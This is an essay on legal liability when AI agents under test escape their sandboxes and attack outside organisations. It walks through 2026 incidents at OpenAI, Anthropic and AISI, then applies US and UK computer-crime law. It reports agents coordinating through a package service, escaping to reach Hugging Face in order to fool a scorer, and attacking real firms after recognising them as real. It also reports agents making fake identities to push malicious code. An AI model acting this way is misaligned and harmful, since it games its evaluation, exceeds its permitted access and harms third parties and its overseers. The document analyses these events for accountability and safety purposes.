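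The terms differ between evaluators. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of work inside OpenAI, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will study OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, with access to several models and their unedited chains of thought. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power and must approve each member of the team. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

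Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the worst behaviour appears in one of them. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

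Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that an agent had once escaped its sandbox, Apollo couldn't publish that on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

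*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such delays are common in security research and often sensible, because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. They do more harm when customers could protect themselves immediately, for example by switching off one of the agent's tools.

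Companies already controlled the disclosure of non-public information before these agreements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. The right to tell readers about redactions is a useful check on that control, but evaluators may hesitate to use it against a company they want to invite them back. Transluce, for instance, expects to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access.

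### When the agent goes further than its tester asked

Suppose the invoice researcher asks the agent to find a missing invoice. The agent discovers a password in an old email and uses it to log in to a supplier's server. She didn't ask for the login and would have stopped it if she had been watching, but none of the protections clearly covers her.

The Justice Department's policy may help the tester a little. One of its conditions is that the research be designed to avoid harm, so she would have a much better argument if she had blocked outside addresses than if she had given the agent open access to the internet. But the policy describes someone who accesses a computer solely to test or correct a flaw, and she had no plan to test the supplier's server. Even if federal prosecutors don't charge her, the supplier can still sue.

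The legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed would stop only the developer from suing, since a developer can't waive the supplier's rights. The Copyright Office's statement doesn't help either, because none of the three techniques it discusses involves breaking into a third party's server.

HackerOne's framework comes closest, because participating companies promise to support researchers against third parties. But that promise covers only authorised research, and no developer can authorise a test of its customer's supplier. A company could argue that its support ended when the agent left the permitted systems. The researcher could fairly reply that she gave an ordinary instruction within the rules and had permission to investigate misbehaviour by the company's own agent. Even if she won that argument, "support" might mean a letter on her behalf rather than money for her defence.

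GitHub, the software-hosting company, covers accidents better by promising not to take legal action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its testing policy. It also won't share even non-identifying details of a researcher's report with an affected third party until that party promises not to take legal action against the researcher. This condition protects her only if the third party agrees, and a supplier that finds the intrusion in its own logs has no need to make that promise.

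Invited evaluators have a similar gap. The terms Transluce published cover access, pay, staff, disputes and publication, but not responsibility for an agent that reaches a third party's computer. An evaluator using OpenAI's equipment and infrastructure can at least argue that OpenAI shared responsibility for containing the agent. On August 31, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

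A safe harbour for agent testing should address actions the tester didn't request. A developer could promise not to sue the tester, and to cover the losses of any third party whose system the agent affected, if the tester had blocked outside addresses, monitored the run, stopped it at the first sign of trouble and promptly told the system's owner. The owner could still sue, but the tester would no longer have to pay for harm caused by the developer's agent.

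## Tests that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents they were testing had attacked outside organisations that had not agreed to take part. Legal responsibility depends largely on what the testers knew beforehand and could have prevented, so the order of events matters as much as the damage.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

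#### The test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym's 898 hacking tasks to measure what its models could do, so it could choose suitable safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the test ran without the standing instructions, automatic review of risky actions, or filters against dangerous hacking used in the company's products. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the models were also less likely than usual to refuse hacking requests.

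That left the sandbox to contain the agents. It gave them no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed while looking for ways to cheat. After the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A claimant could argue that this precaution would have been easy to take. Unlike refusals, an instruction to stay within bounds would not necessarily have lowered a score that an agent earned honestly.

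#### The warnings from May to July

The first signs in the technical report date from May 8, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, agents had used the service to get online. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

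Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated project used login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. The technical report doesn't say whether anyone at the company noticed the agents' activity at the time.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

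OpenAI's staff had identified both the test and much of the behaviour two weeks before the intrusion, which is probably the most damaging fact for the company. In its favour, the alert concerned activity inside its own network, and an agent that scans its owner's computers has not yet harmed an outsider. But another team had already seen agents get online in May. If the responders had known that, letting the run continue would have looked much riskier.

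The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed on July 4. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator privileges. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service. OpenAI reported the flaw to the supplier on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published the same day says they "should have". A claimant's lawyer would quote the blog post, since "should" comes closer to admitting a lack of care.

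#### The intrusion and the disclosures

By July 8, agents had regained internet access by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might host material about ExploitGym, and on July 10 one of them found 14 working user credentials exposed on the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers and gain administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

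Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then, the company knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible for the attack but not whose system it was, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were breaking into the company's own research systems, and an alert about this on July 19 led staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to replace them, but it had already replaced two in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July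 21, eight days after the intrusion ended.

#### The scale and the damage

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by an OpenAI agent from July 9 to July 13, most of which failed, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it asked them to simulate the command rather than carry it out.

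Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A summary with the same title by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

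Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the answers, but METR concluded they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. METR's explanation is better supported, because its team could read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face could not. Many agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them.

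METR also found that some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. One described using a leaked token against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Others refused. The agents' reasoning is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew, because the company's monitors for such reasoning did not cover these tests.

Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to concern ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The agents also read technical records of customers' searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

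The company lost more than its customers did. Agents collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They altered one private repository, though the change never reached a live product. They also copied some private data into public datasets on the site, in one case after encrypting it.

OpenAI's statement, as updated on July 28, lists four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face that agents used during the incident. The agents only read two of the accounts, but they stored data in the third and relayed their traffic through the fourth. Agents also took control of a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, but did not breach Modal's own platform.

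#### How far to trust the account

Most of the evidence about May and June comes from OpenAI. METR's team concentrated on July 7 to 13, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the safeguards and of the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

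METR therefore can't confirm who at OpenAI knew about the warnings. Still, the company has admitted several damaging facts, including the advice of June 27, and had little reason to invent them. Its statements about what its leaders did not know are more favourable to it and deserve closer checking.

### Anthropic and three organisations

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents occurred in April.

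All six involved exercises supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company. The model's task in each was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The filters and monitoring Anthropic uses in its products were off, but the models still had their safety training.

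The most serious harm came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real website, and when the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop.

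Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had at first reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

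An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic halted its hacking tests on July 23 and identified all three incidents the next day. It sent notices to Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without the review. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without authorisation.

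Anthropic considers the three July cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This fairly explains how the attacks began, since the models had false information about where they were, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company. An operational failure may not carry less legal risk either, because people were responsible for checking the connection, though it is less clear which people. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but this is a common engineering practice and not an admission of liability.

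### The AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of simulated hacking challenges with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters because it wanted to see what the models could do with the tools available to a human attacker.

Between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

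On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. It has found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. These flaws can't explain all the misbehavior, since it also occurred in runs where the agents had the instructions they needed.

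The timing is awkward for AISI because its agents began attacking outsiders four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI could reply that its problem was different, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed sandbox. On July 24, Anthropic found Mythos 5 attacking real systems, but it did not announce this until July 30, after AISI's runs had ended.

### Incidents in October

Smaller testers have had similar problems. WorkOS, a maker of developer tools, found that someone had retrieved customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher then came forward to say an agent had escaped from a sandbox during a hacking test. WorkOS accepts that the contact was unintended and lists four of its own security gaps that let the agent in. The explanation depends heavily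 on the researcher's word, and attackers have used the same agent software, ARTEX, in deliberate intrusions.

Three events that month affected the research group Epoch AI. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes agents that probed the group's site and impersonated its staff during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data. The evaluation tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so teams that aren't measuring hacking skill may also need to protect outsiders.

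### What each tester knew, controlled and missed

| Tester | Knew before the attacks | Controlled | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents had got online in May and taken over the package service by July 5 | The models, the sandbox and the decision to restart | The link between the warnings, and the intrusion itself until July 20 |
| Anthropic | Of no open connection, by its own account | The models and prompts, but only part of the environment | The live connection, and intrusions dating back to April |
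| AISI | That the agents had internet access and no hacking filters | The environment, the network and the instructions | That agents might use the internet against real people |

OpenAI had the most warning, and it also had a tool that might have prevented the attack. It estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that a separate OpenAI post, published in the same week as the company's disclosure, described the same research model escaping from sandboxes in other tests. A court would want to know when OpenAI first learned of those escapes, which the date of the post doesn't show.

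Anthropic had less warning, but an easier precaution was available to it. It accepts that carefully checking every internet connection before the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. AISI closely limited network access in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to do this and chose not to in this one.

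## Criminal liability when nobody intended the intrusion

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all describe their agents' attacks on outsiders as unintended, and nothing published so far contradicts them. Lack of intent matters more in criminal law than in civil law, because for most crimes a prosecutor must prove a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. The main computer misuse offences have a demanding mental element. A tester can therefore be seriously at fault, and owe a great deal of money, without having committed a crime.

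### The American offences, element by element

The CFAA offences that best fit an escaped test are section 1030(a)(2), on intentional unauthorised access to information, and section 1030(a)(5), on damage (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*).

Section 1030(a)(5) has three limbs. Limb (A) applies to someone who knowingly sends a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage. It does not require access. Limb (B) applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, which roughly means seeing a serious risk of damage and ignoring it. Limb (C) requires the same intentional access but no particular state of mind about the damage, so accidental damage is enough if it also causes loss.

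| Offence | What the accused must do, and with what state of mind | Result | State of mind about the result | Usual maximum sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation or beyond it | Obtaining information | None stated | 1 year, or 5 if, for example, the aim was commercial advantage |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send code or a command | Damage | Intent | 10 years |
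| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss | None | 1 year |

The longer sentences for damage generally require one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year or damage to at least ten computers. The victim's costs of investigation and repair count as loss, so an intrusion as large as the one at Hugging Face would easily meet the $5,000 threshold. If an agent only reads a database without impairing it, its conduct fits (a)(2) better than (a)(5).

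In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in section 1030(a)(2). In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit quoted the Senate committee's explanation that the law should not reach "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Prosecutors also have to prove what the accused knew about authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance requiring them to be ready to show that the accused was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized" at the time. A developer that learns of an intrusion a week after it ended would seem to fall outside that description.

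Limb (A) has the same difficulty. Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious package that fifteen real systems ran. Publishing it looks like sending harmful code, but it would be hard to show that any person knowingly sent it, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the package.

### Whether a reckless test is enough

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, make the best-known argument for criminal liability in *AI Gone Rogue*. They point out that limb (B) already contains a recklessness standard. In their view, a prosecutor could call it reckless to switch off a highly capable model's safeguards, leave it a restricted internet connection and tell it to exploit software flaws.

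The evidence of recklessness has become stronger since they wrote on August 3. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got online in May and taken control of the package service in June. If limb (B) required only a reckless test, a prosecutor might have a reasonable case.

Under limb (B), recklessness concerns the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A burglar who breaks into a warehouse, lights a candle to see by and burns the building down fits this description, because he meant to enter and was reckless about the fire. A haulier who parks a lorry with bad brakes on the hill above may be just as reckless, but if the lorry rolls through the warehouse wall, the haulier has not broken in. On the published facts, OpenAI looks much more like the haulier.

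Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. The university's Tech Policy Lab, which he co-directs, reports his view that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he defined as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That definition is closer to knowledge than the usual American criminal law test for recklessness, which requires only consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under either definition, a prosecutor using limb (B) would still need to show an intentional access.

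### Whose access it was

The agent cannot be the defendant, because the CFAA punishes people and organisations. A prosecutor would have to treat the agent's access as the tester's. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity offers some support for this, because treating an agent as its user's tool could mean that the tester accesses whatever the agent accesses.

Another federal law, section 2(b) of Title 18, could lead to the same result. It punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it themselves, even if the one who carried out the act is innocent. But "wilfully" requires proof of the tester's own state of mind. A charge of helping with a crime also requires proof of the accused's state of mind. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, courts demand a heightened showing of intent for secondary liability, so carelessness is not enough.

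Both routes can attribute the access to the tester, but neither establishes that it was intentional. Cohen and colleagues try to establish intent by drawing on two earlier cases in which people launched software that did more harm than they wanted.

#### The Morris worm

In 1988 Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted to show how weak network security was. The worm got in by exploiting flaws in two common programs, exploiting trust between machines, and guessing passwords. To avoid overloading computers, Morris made it check whether each machine already had a copy. Because a defender could fake the presence of a copy, he made the worm copy itself one time in seven even when it detected one. That was far too often, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres.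 Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld his conviction, holding that "intentionally" applied to the access, not the damage. He was convicted under an older version of section 1030(a)(5), but subparagraphs (B) and (C) of the current version have a similar structure.

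Cohen and colleagues stress that the worm did its damage without further direction from its creator. That part of the case does help a prosecutor, because Morris did not choose each computer and nobody thought liability required him to. A developer that wanted its agents to break into whatever they found online could not escape liability by saying it did not know of Hugging Face.

However, Morris designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account. He released it from MIT to hide its origin, and made it hard to detect. ExploitGym's testers wanted their agents to break into test machines. A closer comparison would be a student who tested a worm on a sealed laboratory network and saw it escape through a cable he had overlooked. The court did not have to decide such a case, but it explained the intent requirement as protection for people who inadvertently enter other people's computers,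 which would help the student.

#### Porsche's radio update

*Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) is a weaker precedent because it was a civil case, and the federal court in Georgia considered it before hearing any evidence. According to the law firm Seyfarth, a car owner claimed that the radio company Sirius XM, with Porsche's help, sent a signal during a 2020 promotion that caused a serious fault in his car's communication system. Porsche argued that he had not alleged that it intended to send anything.

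The judge let the claim continue. Under the ruling, as quoted by Seyfarth, intent requires only that access "not be a careless or inadvertent mistake", and helping to send the update could be enough. The owners later proposed a settlement under which Porsche would fund repairs of up to $7,500 per affected vehicle, so the case gives little guidance on what they could have proved.

The ruling sets a low bar, but an escaped test may not meet it. Whoever sent the radio signal meant it to reach customers' cars, and only the fault was unexpected. A developer whose agent escapes will say that the contact itself was a mistake, which is the situation the Georgia judge excluded. A prosecutor's best reply would be that an escape is no longer inadvertent once the developer has seen several and keeps running the same test.

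### Wilful blindness and earlier warnings

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as though they knew it. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness and negligence, so ignoring an obvious risk is not enough.

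If a security engineer warns a manager that agents are probably attacking strangers' servers, and the manager then has the network logs switched off so that nobody can confirm it, that would be strong evidence of wilful blindness. The evidence would be much weaker if the manager never read the warning, or read it and wrongly thought the problem was fixed.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and a failure to respond to repeated misbehaviour could all affect a case. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports similar allegations in California's civil lawsuit, which claims that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Proof of this would be good evidence of carelessness. But missing a warning is different from deliberately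 avoiding one, so a criminal prosecutor would need to show that someone understood the warnings and chose not to find out more.

OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests in July is evidence for both sides. It went ahead despite the earlier warnings, but it first repaired the package service, which suggests that it wanted the agents to stay inside.

Wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, whereas (a)(2) and limb (B) require intentional access. The doctrine could help prove that a tester knew the access was unauthorised, but a court might still want separate proof that the tester intended the access.

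Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, takes a tougher view of repeated incidents. He told Johnson that only the first organisation could plead ignorance of what its agents might do, and that another such incident would be "at a minimum knowing". He is right that ignorance is now a poor excuse, and Calo also thinks it shouldn't be hard to prove that such incidents can be anticipated. But knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular agent will. Car makers know that some of their cars will hit pedestrians, but nobody takes that as proof that they intend each collision.

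### An order, a vague goal and a bounded test

Alston & Bird divides cases of autonomous hacking according to what the person asked for. If a sales director tells an agent to break into a rival's server and copy the price list, she has the intent the CFAA requires, and the agent is her means of doing it. She could be guilty even if the agent fails, because the law also punishes attempts.

Now suppose she asks only for the rival's prices, and the agent breaks into the server on its own initiative. Alston & Bird think a court would consider whether the intrusion was a sufficiently foreseeable result of her instructions. Foreseeability alone shouldn't be enough for an offence that requires intentional access, but a jury could use it to infer what she meant. If she gave the job to an ordinary shopping assistant, she probably expected it to read public web pages. If she chose an agent built for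 hacking, told it to do whatever it took and asked it not to explain its methods, the jury might conclude that she wanted a break-in but avoided asking for one explicitly.

What she learns afterwards matters too. If the agent reports that it used a stolen password and she sends it back for next month's prices, she can't say she didn't know how it would get them. The Melbourne gym user would have been in a similar position if he had repeated his request after the agent explained how it had moved him up the list.

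A tester who runs a bounded test, giving an agent a target on a private network and trying to keep it there, has evidence that she didn't intend it to enter a stranger's computer. AISI's July exercises fall between a test with a vague goal and a bounded one, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and didn't instruct them to leave outsiders alone. AISI could still argue that it mistakenly expected the models' safety training to restrain them, and so didn't intend an intrusion.

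The tester's legal position changes if she discovers that the agent is on an outsider's computer and lets it continue. She then knows that the owner hasn't agreed, so a prosecutor could argue that the later access is intentional, even if the first login was an accident. Curiosity about what the agent does next would not excuse her decision. Testers should therefore stop a run as soon as they suspect that it has reached an outsider's computer, and investigate afterwards.

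### When the accused is a company

The CFAA applies to companies as well as individuals. In federal courts, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

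Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but also that a prosecutor lacks a human intent to attribute to OpenAI. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face, the court could attribute the employee's intent to the company. It can't do that with an agent unless it is willing to treat software as having a guilty mind. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, as saying that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

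A prosecutor might instead combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. This could matter for OpenAI, where one team had seen agents get online and another had seen them scanning the network. But courts have been more reluctant to find that a company had an intention that none of its employees had, and OpenAI's problem was partly that nobody combined what the teams had seen.

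In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a way for courts to use evidence about an agent without treating the agent as a person. A court would examine the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then graph how the developers, deployers, users and software influenced one another, and use the graph to divide responsibility among the people.

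For the Hugging Face attack, such a court could consider OpenAI's decision to run the test without its usual filters, and METR's findings that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and that some recognised their access as arguably unauthorised. The proposal seems most useful for judging whether OpenAI took enough care. It is less useful for judging intent, because an agent that leaves its test is pursuing something its developer didn't ask for. Clear evidence that the agent chose the intrusion does little to show that anyone at the company did. Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies cover civil liability, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, and none concerns a hacking prosecution.

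Blame can fall on whoever was closest to the machine, however little control that person had. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver was charged and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A junior tester who starts a red-teaming run could be exposed in the same way, and so has reason to keep a copy of the managers' approval.

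### What American prosecutors have said

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. As quoted by Cohen and colleagues, section 4 tells the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to illegally access or damage computers. The section mentions using agents to take data that is later used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

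The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order creates no new offences and relies on existing laws, including those on identity fraud and wire fraud. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect on criminal law when they conclude that testers may now face exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. An order to prioritise illegal access makes prosecutors more likely to investigate a case, but they still have to prove every element of an offence. The order's reference to later criminal use also fits a thief better than a developer whose agents were cheating on a test.

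Senior officials have been inconsistent about who should be investigated. Tucker reported on September 24 that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, had told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which would exclude the testers in the July incidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, promising to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Neither statement would prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges if better evidence emerged.

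Former prosecutors also disagree. Leonard Bailey, who led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present law. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, and might make an example of one. Zweiback's point would be strongest if an investigation found internal messages showing that someone expected an intrusion and accepted it. On the evidence published so far, Bailey's assessment is more convincing because it matches the wording of the offences.

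Courts also have a reason not to stretch that wording. EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) criticises the CFAA as outdated and vague, and says it never explains what "without authorization" means. If courts treated launching a risky agent as intentional access to everything it reached, the rule would cover both OpenAI and a university researcher whose agent unexpectedly logs in to a supplier's server. The researcher could face prison for a mistake and, unlike a large company, might not be able to afford a legal defence.

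No criminal charge over the July incidents appears to have become public by early December 2026. The known government actions are civil or regulatory. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California sued the company in November, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

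### The position in Britain

British prosecutors would face much the same problem. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires an intent to secure access, and the accused must know that the access is unauthorised. The intent needn't be aimed at any particular computer, so someone who releases an agent to break into whatever it can find could be guilty. But a tester who wants the agent to attack only a practice network doesn't intend any unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the intent required by section 1 appears to be missing.

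Section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor because it includes recklessness. It applies to a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. "Doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, which may be wide enough to cover the use of an agent, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

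The difficulty is the same as in limb (B) of the American law. HSF Kramer read recklessness in section 3 as being about the harm a deliberate act might do, so it wouldn't apply to someone who didn't know the act against an outsider would happen. A tester who deliberately sends an agent into a stranger's server, hoping the server won't crash, could be reckless in this sense, but one who carelessly leaves the sandbox open is not. Section 3ZA, a more serious offence, covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, for example to human welfare or the economy, but the accused must again know that the act is unauthorised.

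Companies are harder to prosecute because British courts have traditionally required the guilty state of mind to belong to someone senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind", which is rarely the engineer running a test. In 2023, Parliament began widening this rule to cover senior managers, starting with economic crimes.

Mishcon de Reya suggest that the law may have a gap, and ask whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do serious harm online. Criminal law already punishes some dangerous conduct without proof that anyone wanted the result. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for instance, a British employer can commit a crime by failing to take reasonably practicable steps to protect the public from its work. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, made a similar point to Tucker, comparing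 a developer to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage, knowing that the tiger could hurt someone but not wanting it to.

An offence of negligent release would be too broad. Almost any capable agent with internet access could cause cyber harm, so a small firm or a student might commit a crime through one wrong network setting. The threat of prosecution could also discourage testers from telling victims about unnoticed intrusions, as Anthropic did.

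An offence limited to recklessness would be easier to justify. Parliament could require proof that the accused knew of a serious risk that the agent would attack outsiders, unreasonably ran the test anyway, and caused an intrusion. Such a law would cover a developer that understood that its agent had repeatedly escaped and carried on without fixing the cause, but not one that misread its first warning. The recklessness would also lie in the decision to run the test, as Cohen and colleagues' argument requires.

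## Who pays for damage done during a test

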